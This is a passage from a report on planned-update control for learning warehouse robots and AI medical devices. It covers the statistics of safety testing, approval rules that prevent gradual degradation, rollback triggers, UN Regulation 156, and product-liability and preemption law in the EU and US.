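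The maker can instead count failures, which are more common. In this plan, a failure is a pass in which the planner had a person in view and still gave a command that the fixed controller had to block. These failures hurt nobody as long as the controller works, so the maker can count them both in simulation and on real robots.

If a version fails in a fraction *p* of passes, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, known as the 95% upper bound:

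*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred clean passes therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 clean passes, and it needs them again for every update. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs.

The test also rejects many good versions. A planner that fails on average once in 20,000 passes is twice as safe as the target, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 passes without a failure. Even one that fails once in 100,000 would be rejected about a quarter of the time. A planner must be much safer than the target to pass regularly.

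The runs also have to be independent. If the maker replays 300 recorded scenes 100 times each, the 30,000 runs may provide little more evidence than 300 would, and 300 runs support a bound of only 1 in 100. The scenes have to differ in the ways that matter, such as the width of the aisle, the lighting and what people are doing.

### What happens over many updates

A test that works well once can fail over a series of updates. Suppose each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. If the maker submits twenty unsafe versions over the robot's life, the chance that at least one passes is

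1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If only five of the twenty versions were unsafe, the chance would still be 23%. To bring it down to 5% for all twenty, the maker has to reduce the chance for each version to 0.25%. That takes about 60,000 clean passes instead of the 30,000 in the plan.

Small losses can add up when each new version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. If the maker lets each update lower the share of test scenes the robot handles correctly by 1 percentage point, ten updates can lower it by 10 points even though each one passed. Similarly, a robot allowed to pass people 5 centimetres closer each month can go from a distance of 1 metre to 0.4 metres in a year. The maker therefore has to compare each version with a fixed baseline.

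Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model, and tried several rules for approving them. A version could pass if it improved on either sensitivity or specificity and was no more than 5 points worse on the other. They ran each simulation 50 times.

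In one scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next, so both fell by 1.25 points with every two approvals. In another scenario, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then worsened for ten, improved for ten, and so on. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

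| Rule for approving a new version | Proposals that slowly worsen | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never approve one | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare it with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare it with the first version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare it with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposed version only with the last approved one lost about 7 points when the proposals slowly worsened. Comparing with the original version prevented that loss, but when the proposals rose and fell in quality, it let the company discard later improvements, because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still beat the original. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems. In these simulations, that rule also capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any 15 rounds by making each test stricter when many tests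 had been run recently.

Strict approval delays improvements. When the company only retrained its model on more and more data, the rule that compared each proposal with all approved versions averaged a sensitivity of 82.5% over the whole period, against 92.2% for approving every proposal immediately. The final versions were almost equally good, so the lower average came from waiting. For a robot, waiting could mean leaving a known hazard in place. The plan therefore lets the maker skip the full tests for emergency changes that only make the robot slower, keep it further from people or switch it off.

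These results come from simulated classifiers, but a robot's actions also change how the people around it behave. Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that the patients stay the same. When they let the ranking of good and bad versions change over time, their careful rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original version would have scored 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) is about finding approval rules that control errors when the data shift. A warehouse changes whenever it hires temporary staff for Christmas or moves its shelves, so the maker should add new scenes to the tests every year while keeping the old ones.

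Feng and colleagues also doubt that an automatic rule can control errors indefinitely and still approve good changes quickly. They suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years, with the automatic rule used in between. The plan's two-year review follows that suggestion.

### A trial on a few robots

Simulated people do not behave exactly like real ones, so a version that passes the tests goes first to 20 robots at four sites. If each robot makes 100 trips a day and passes two people per trip, the 20 robots pass people 4,000 times a day and 40,000 times in ten working days. A version that fails once in 1,000 passes has less than a 2% chance of getting through the first day without a failure.

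The maker stops the trial at the first failure. It may restart the trial only if it finds that something other than the new version, such as a loose scanner, caused the failure. The fixed controller stays on throughout, and the staff know which robots are taking part. At least one site should have regular visitors, since they know least about the robot.

### Monitoring and rollback

After release, the maker checks how far each robot stays from people, how often the fixed controller intervenes and how often the robot brakes hard. The maker needs figures for each robot because a change in one robot barely shows in the fleet's average. If one robot in 1,000 starts passing people 12 centimetres closer, the average distance falls by about a tenth of a millimetre.

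Vehicle regulators are also relying more on monitoring after sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted international rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June. Manufacturers must present a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor their vehicles in service and report what they find.

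In the example plan, any of these events returns a robot to the last safe version:

- The robot touches a person.
- Its average distance over a week is 10 centimetres shorter than the tests predicted.
- The fixed controller blocks twice as many commands as it did with the previous version.
- The robot sends no monitoring data for a week.

The maker stores the last safe version on the robot itself, so that the robot can go back to it without an internet connection. Before switching back, the robot saves the sensor recordings and a copy of the version that caused the problem, because an injured person may need them.

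Under UN Regulation No. 156, if a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This rule doesn't cover a planner that has learned to drive dangerously, because the planner would install without any error. The plan therefore needs rollback triggers based on behaviour.

Rolling back to an earlier version can also create hazards. An older planner may not work with a new type of scanner, or may not have been trained on the warehouse's new layout. The UN rule requires carmakers to check that an update suits each vehicle's last known configuration before they issue it, and the robot's maker should do the same before a rollback. The maker should also remove the bad version's trips from the training data, or the next version may learn the same behavior. If no earlier version is safe, the robot has to park somewhere that does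 not block an exit.

### Version records and signatures

UN Regulation No. 156 requires the carmaker to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the configuration before and after, and confirmation that the update passed its checks. The carmaker must also identify how the updated system depends on others and assess whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. These steps would have exposed the problem in variant A, where the scanner's original tests no longer covered the robot once it drove closer to people.

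The regulation requires the documents supporting an approval to remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. The example plan sets a similar period for keeping the learned models, because a list of version numbers is not enough to replay an accident.

Carmakers must have their software update process audited by an approval authority, which issues a certificate for up to three years and can withdraw it. The United Kingdom's authority interviews staff as part of its assessments, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The EU applies the rule to manufacturers whose updates affect approved characteristics after registration, and has done so for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for new complete vehicles since July 2026.

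The regulation is still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records that in November 2025, 42 of the 43 contracting parties present voted for a revised version, the 01 series of amendments. Working papers listed there describe a dispute that also matters for robots. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a maker's update process and another had approved the vehicle, and proposed that the same authority do both. The United Kingdom replied that this would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, and suggested that the authorities exchange information instead.

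No outside authority has to approve the update process for the variant A robot, so the signatures inside the company matter more. In the example plan, the lead developer signs a statement of what changed, and a tester who did not work on the model signs the test results. The head of safety, who must not report to the manager responsible for delivery speed, then decides whether to release the update. The maker could also pay an independent laboratory to review the plan before the first sale. That would probably be more useful than having it check each release, because a weak pass mark in the plan would affect every release.

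### When a new assessment is due

Under the plan, the maker needs a new assessment before it changes anything on the fixed list, raises the permitted overhang of crates, replaces the planner with a different kind of model, or relaxes the plan's own tests or triggers. It also needs one before it sells the robot for use in places such as hospitals, where people move differently.

The two-year review compares the current robot with the one the maker originally assessed. At 76 centimetres, for instance, the robot would still be within the plan, but it would rely on the assumptions about crates and people much more than it did at 1 metre.

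These triggers are stricter than the law, so many of the plan's reassessments would be voluntary. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned change that increases the risk is a substantial modification only if it also requires certain new protective measures.

### Robots that learn on the device

On-device learning leaves no time for these tests or the trial, because each robot becomes its own version and immediately starts using what it has learned. UN Regulation No. 156 does not fit this case well, since it defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", and a robot that adjusts its own parameters receives no package.

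Aviation regulators have been more cautious still. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning is built around models that developers train and then freeze before approval. EASA (2026) announced a draft Issue 03, open for comments until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning among other changes. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning and freeze it afterwards, so this addition does not by itself permit learning in flight. The draft also explores operations with no human user present, which is closer to the warehouse robot's situation.

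On-device learning also distributes risk differently from monthly releases. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and each robot that learns by itself has a 1% chance of becoming unsafe in any month. With 1,000 robots, both give an average of ten unsafe robots a month. A release usually makes none of the robots unsafe but occasionally makes all 1,000 unsafe at once, which the maker should notice quickly. With on-device learning, if the robots go wrong independently, there is a more than 99.99% chance that at least one is unsafe in a given month, and the unsafe ones are scattered among hundreds that work normally.

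If every robot changed daily, it would take 60 million simulated passes a day to test them all as thoroughly as a release. A less demanding approach is for each robot to train a copy of its planner while it keeps driving with the old one. While charging overnight, the robot tests the copy in simulation and loads it only if the copy passes. A thousand ten-second scenes take less than three hours at normal speed. If the copy passes all of them, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 333. That evidence is about sixty times weaker than the evidence for a release, so the fixed controller has to prevent more of the harm.

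The nightly test should draw its scenes at random from a large collection, because selecting on the same thousand scenes every night would favour copies that happen to do well on them. It must also compare the copy with the planner as sold. A robot that drifts by 4 millimetres a day would pass any comparison with the previous night's version, but a limit of 10 centimetres of drift from the original would stop it after 25 days. Each night's accepted copy has a date and can be saved, so an expert could later find the version that was running when somebody was hurt.

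Holding every update for an overnight test would remove much of the value of robots that adapt at once, such as those from Skylark Labs, which store new records within one cycle of the controller. The maker of such a robot could allow immediate updates for a few low-risk records, such as how long each aisle takes to cross, and hold the rest for the overnight test. The plan should still cover crossing times, because they affect which aisles the robot chooses and so how many people it meets.

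## Does following an approved plan protect the maker from liability?

A maker that follows a change-control plan can still lose in court. In the European Union, the plan is evidence about whether the robot was defective. In the United States, federal approval can bar a claim, but only for some medical devices.

### Compliance as evidence in the European Union

Article 7(2)(f) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider relevant product safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. Compliance helps the maker, but a compliant product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Suppose the robot keeps to its plan and passes the technician at 75 centimetres, but the crate sticks out by 80 centimetres and breaks the technician's wrist. The maker can show that the distance was within the limits it had tested,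 but the technician can reply that people expect a delivery robot to allow for badly loaded crates.

Article 11(1)(d) gives the maker a defence if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. Under recital 49, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. If a law required every robot to sound a loud horn when it braked, and the horn startled a worker off a ladder, the maker could use this defence. The defence would not cover the 75-centimetre minimum, because no law required that distance. Even if a notified body had approved it, the maker could have chosen a larger one.

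A harder case involves variant B, where the stopping function learns. Suppose the maker discovers in May that the function misses people who are kneeling. It has a correction ready, but the notified body does not approve it until August, and in July a robot hits somebody. The maker will argue that the law prevented it from installing the correction. This defence should fail, because the defect came from the maker's own software and no law required the robots to keep running in the meantime.

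### Departing from the plan

Breaching a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption that the product is defective, which the maker can rebut. A plan is the maker's own document, so departing from it does not automatically breach such a rule.

The effect of breaking the plan depends on which term the maker broke. If a bug let the robot pass people at 70 centimetres, the maker probably also breached Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, because the 75-centimetre minimum was how it kept the robot from learning something hazardous. The presumption would come from Annex III, and the technician would use the plan to show where the safe limit was. If the maker instead reviewed the robots' records monthly after promising to do so weekly, it broke no safety rule, but the technician could still use the lapse as evidence of negligence.

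A maker breaks the law if it substantially modifies a robot without the required new assessment. But the presumption applies when the product itself fails a requirement meant to prevent the damage, and the maker can argue that it only skipped a procedure. The technician should therefore look for a safety requirement that the unassessed version failed to meet.

### How a broad plan can end claims early

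A plan can also affect how long the maker remains liable. A planned change is generally not a substantial modification, so a broader plan leaves fewer changes that could restart the ten-year limit on claims.

Suppose the maker could have written either of two plans before selling the robot. The narrow plan allows speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. The broad plan allows up to 2.5 metres per second if the maker adds scanners and connects them to the stopping function. The timeline assumes that a court follows recital 40 and treats a substantially modified robot as newly put into service.

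| Date | Broad plan | Narrow plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027: the maker sells the robot | Ten-year period begins | Ten-year period begins |
| 1 March 2033: an update raises the speed to 2.5 metres per second, and the maker adds the scanners | Planned change; no new assessment and no new period | Substantial modification; new assessment and a new ten-year period |
| 1 March 2037 | Right to compensation ends | Claims remain possible |
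| 10 June 2038: the robot injures a technician | No claim under the Directive | Claim possible |
| 1 March 2043 | | Right to compensation ends |

The robot, its software and the injury are the same in both columns, so the technician's claim depends on what the maker wrote eleven years earlier.

The broad plan therefore favours the maker after the robot's tenth year, when an injured person would be much better off with a narrow one. During the first ten years, the broad plan does little to weaken an injured person's claim, because the maker cannot escape liability by blaming later software within its control. It may even help the claim, since it records which dangers the maker expected.

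This is easier to defend if the maker showed before the sale that the robot would be safe at 2.5 metres per second. But in variant A, where only the route planner learns, no outside body reviews the plan, so a maker could write a broad plan based on weak evidence and end its liability earlier.

### The definition comes from other laws

The extra scanners matter because the Directive uses the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification, under which a modification is substantial only if it requires certain new protective measures. If the 2033 update had changed only software and needed no new protection, it would not have been substantial under either plan, and the right to compensation would have ended in 2037.

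The result could differ for the rehabilitation robot, because an update can meet the AI Act's definition without requiring new protection. The breadth of the plan therefore matters for many more updates.

The Directive's own fallback test excludes changes that the maker foresaw in its initial risk assessment. Recital 39 describes the test without mentioning foresight, so an injured person might argue that even a foreseen change meets it. This argument will probably fail, because a directive's articles take precedence over its recitals.

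The Machinery Regulation's definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes "foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" but does not specify when the maker must have foreseen or planned them. Read literally, it would exclude every update the maker sends, because the maker plans them all. But recital 39 of the Directive discusses substantial modifications by the original manufacturer, so its lawmakers clearly thought these were possible. It makes more sense to exclude only changes the maker had foreseen or planned before the sale. Otherwise a maker could add a change to its plan in 2032, carry it out in 2033, and avoid starting a new ten-year liability period.

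### When federal approval bars a claim in the United States

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Since 1976, a federal statute has barred states from imposing medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Two Supreme Court decisions largely determine how this affects injured patients.

In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Lora Lohr, who needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990, probably because of a defective lead. The FDA had cleared the lead through the 510(k) route as substantially equivalent to older devices, and had told the company that clearance did not endorse the lead's safety. A 510(k) review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. The Court allowed Lohr's claims to proceed because the FDA had compared the lead with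 older products and had not required any particular design.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the maker of a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. His doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight. Because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as approved. The Court held eight to one that New York law could not require a different design or label. Justice Scalia argued that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped. In dissent, Justice Ginsburg doubted that Congress had meant to leave injured patients without a remedy when it passed a law to protect them.

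Even after *Riegel*, a patient can sue if the maker broke an FDA requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. Lawyers call this a parallel claim, and it is a narrow exception. In March 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that a family's case over a cochlear implant, which had allegedly short-circuited after fluid got in, did not qualify (Reed Smith, *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*).

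Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, so *Lohr* usually governs them. Some courts have begun to extend preemption further. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a federal court in Louisiana became the first to apply it to a device authorised through the De Novo route, a glucose monitor, reasoning that the FDA had set specific rules for such monitors. Tauber (2024), a defence lawyer who welcomes the decision, acknowledges that the overwhelming majority of lower courts have found no preemption without premarket approval.

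The Supreme Court strengthened *Riegel* in 2026 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about warnings on the weedkiller Roundup. According to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Roundup Decision*, seven justices relied on *Riegel* to bar the claim because pesticide law has a clause nearly identical to the one for medical devices. Device makers will cite the decision, but Reed Smith's *Recent FDA Development Warrants Revisiting Tampon Preemption* accepts that applying it to 510(k) devices would mean challenging *Lohr* directly.

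### Changes made under a PCCP

A maker can include a PCCP in an application under any of the three routes (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). No court appears to have decided whether preemption covers a version the maker trained later under such a plan.

Bexis argued in 2019, before Congress passed the PCCP statute, that learning would not weaken the protection of a device with premarket approval. On this view, the FDA decides which changes need another review, and a jury may not second-guess it. Bloomberg Law had reported that the position was less clear. An older case, *Blunt v. Medtronic*, gives makers some support. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) explains that Wisconsin's highest court held that claims about an approved defibrillator stayed barred after the FDA approved a new design. However, the FDA had reviewed both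 designs in that case.

A patient's best argument comes from the statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, the FDA may approve a plan if the device "remains safe and effective without any change", a condition that concerns the original version. *Riegel* protects a device sold in a form that the FDA approved, and the agency has not examined a model trained three years later. The maker can answer that the FDA approved the method and the pass mark, so a state that demanded a stricter pass mark would be adding a requirement. For devices with premarket approval, the maker's argument seems stronger, provided the plan was specific.

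Suppose the FDA's hypothetical intensive care monitor had premarket approval and a plan that required it to detect at least 93% of emergencies. A new version passes the test, then misses an emergency, and the patient dies. A claim that the maker should have kept the detection rate at 95% would probably fail. If the new version had instead failed the test and the maker had repeated the test until it passed, the family could bring a parallel claim, but they would still have to show that the earlier version would have sounded the alarm.

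For a 510(k) device, the FDA may clear a plan only if the device would stay substantially equivalent to its predicate. The review is still about equivalence, so *Lohr* should apply to later versions too. But the FDA can set performance requirements for changes to a cleared device. If it does, the maker can argue, as in *Dickson*, that these are specific federal rules that a state may not add to.

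| Product | The maker followed its plan | The maker departed from its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Device with premarket approval | Claim probably barred | Parallel claim possible |
| De Novo device | Claim possible in most courts | Claim possible |
| 510(k) device | Claim generally possible | Claim possible, with the departure as evidence |
| Warehouse robot | Claim possible, with the plan as evidence of care | Claim possible, with the departure as evidence of carelessness |

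No federal agency approves warehouse robots before sale, and the 1976 clause covers only medical devices. Under the Restatement, compliance with a safety regulation counts in the maker's favour but does not prevent a court from finding a defect. Florida law presumes that a product is not defective if it met the relevant government standards when sold. A plan the maker wrote for itself is not a government standard, so it would not trigger that presumption.

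### Does the plan help the maker or the injured person?

A plan can help a claimant because it lists the dangers its maker foresaw, and American claimants usually have to prove foreseeability. Its figures can also look bad to a jury. The example plan accepts one planner failure in 10,000 passes. If the fixed controller misses one in 1,000 of those failures, a fleet of 1,000 robots that makes 200,000 passes a day will come too close to somebody about once every 50 working days. The technician's lawyer would tell the jury that the maker expected this to happen five times a year and sold the robots anyway.

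The maker can reply that without the controller the harm would have happened 5,000 times a year. This is a good answer in a negligence case and under the risk-utility test, where the jury weighs the design against a safer one. It is weaker under the European Directive, where the maker's care is not a defence. Recital 31 also states that a maker cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

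A maker gains little by not writing down the dangers. The technician can use the reward and the published research to prove what the maker should have known, and not having a plan may itself look careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers of the most advanced AI models already have a duty to document their tests and to plan for halting an unsafe system, so a developer without such a plan would be liable for the resulting damage. That standard comes from a few large AI companies, and a court might not apply it to a small robot maker. But the lack of a plan would be harder to excuse once most competitors had one.

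### Should the law give makers a safe harbour?

A statutory safe harbour would protect makers that follow an approved plan from some or all claims. Most makers of AI medical devices do not use these plans, known as predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), and the protection might encourage more of them to do so. It might also stop juries from punishing a maker for an update that prevented more injuries than it caused.

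Another argument for preemption is uniformity. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026) counts about 450 state AI bills by 2024, of which 113 became law. It proposes a federal preemption clause limited to AI in health care, together with modernised federal oversight. Its main target is conflicting state regulation, but *Riegel* shows that a clause about state "requirements" can also bar injury claims, so Congress would have to decide whether it wanted that result. In 2025 the Senate rejected a broader proposal, a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, by 99 votes to 1.

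Tschider, an American law professor, argues that patients injured by medical AI should still be able to bring product liability claims, because the FDA's clearance process has not dealt effectively with the safety of these systems. The case against immunity is even stronger for warehouse robots, because no agency approves the plan. If makers could gain immunity by following plans they wrote themselves, they would have a strong incentive to write plans that are easy to follow.

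*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers several versions of a safe harbour for developers of advanced AI models. The full version covers only harm from users' misuse. For robots, that might protect a maker when a customer's staff taught the machine bad habits, although a good design should resist such teaching. Another version protects developers only when the harm is below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. That makes sense if the main concern is catastrophe, but robots mostly injure one person at a time, so such a threshold would bar nearly every claim.

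The proposal's softer alternative, a rebuttable presumption in the developer's favour, would suit robots better. If an independent body had approved the plan and the maker could produce complete records, a court could presume that the maker had taken reasonable care. The technician could rebut this by showing that the plan was inadequate or that the maker had ignored it. The presumption should apply only to negligence and punitive damages, so that someone injured by a defective robot could still claim compensation.

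European countries could adopt such a presumption for negligence claims under their national law. They could not extend it to claims under the Directive, because Article 3 bars national rules that are stricter or less strict than the Directive's, and Article 15 bars national limits on the maker's liability. Only the European Union's lawmakers could create a safe harbour for those claims.
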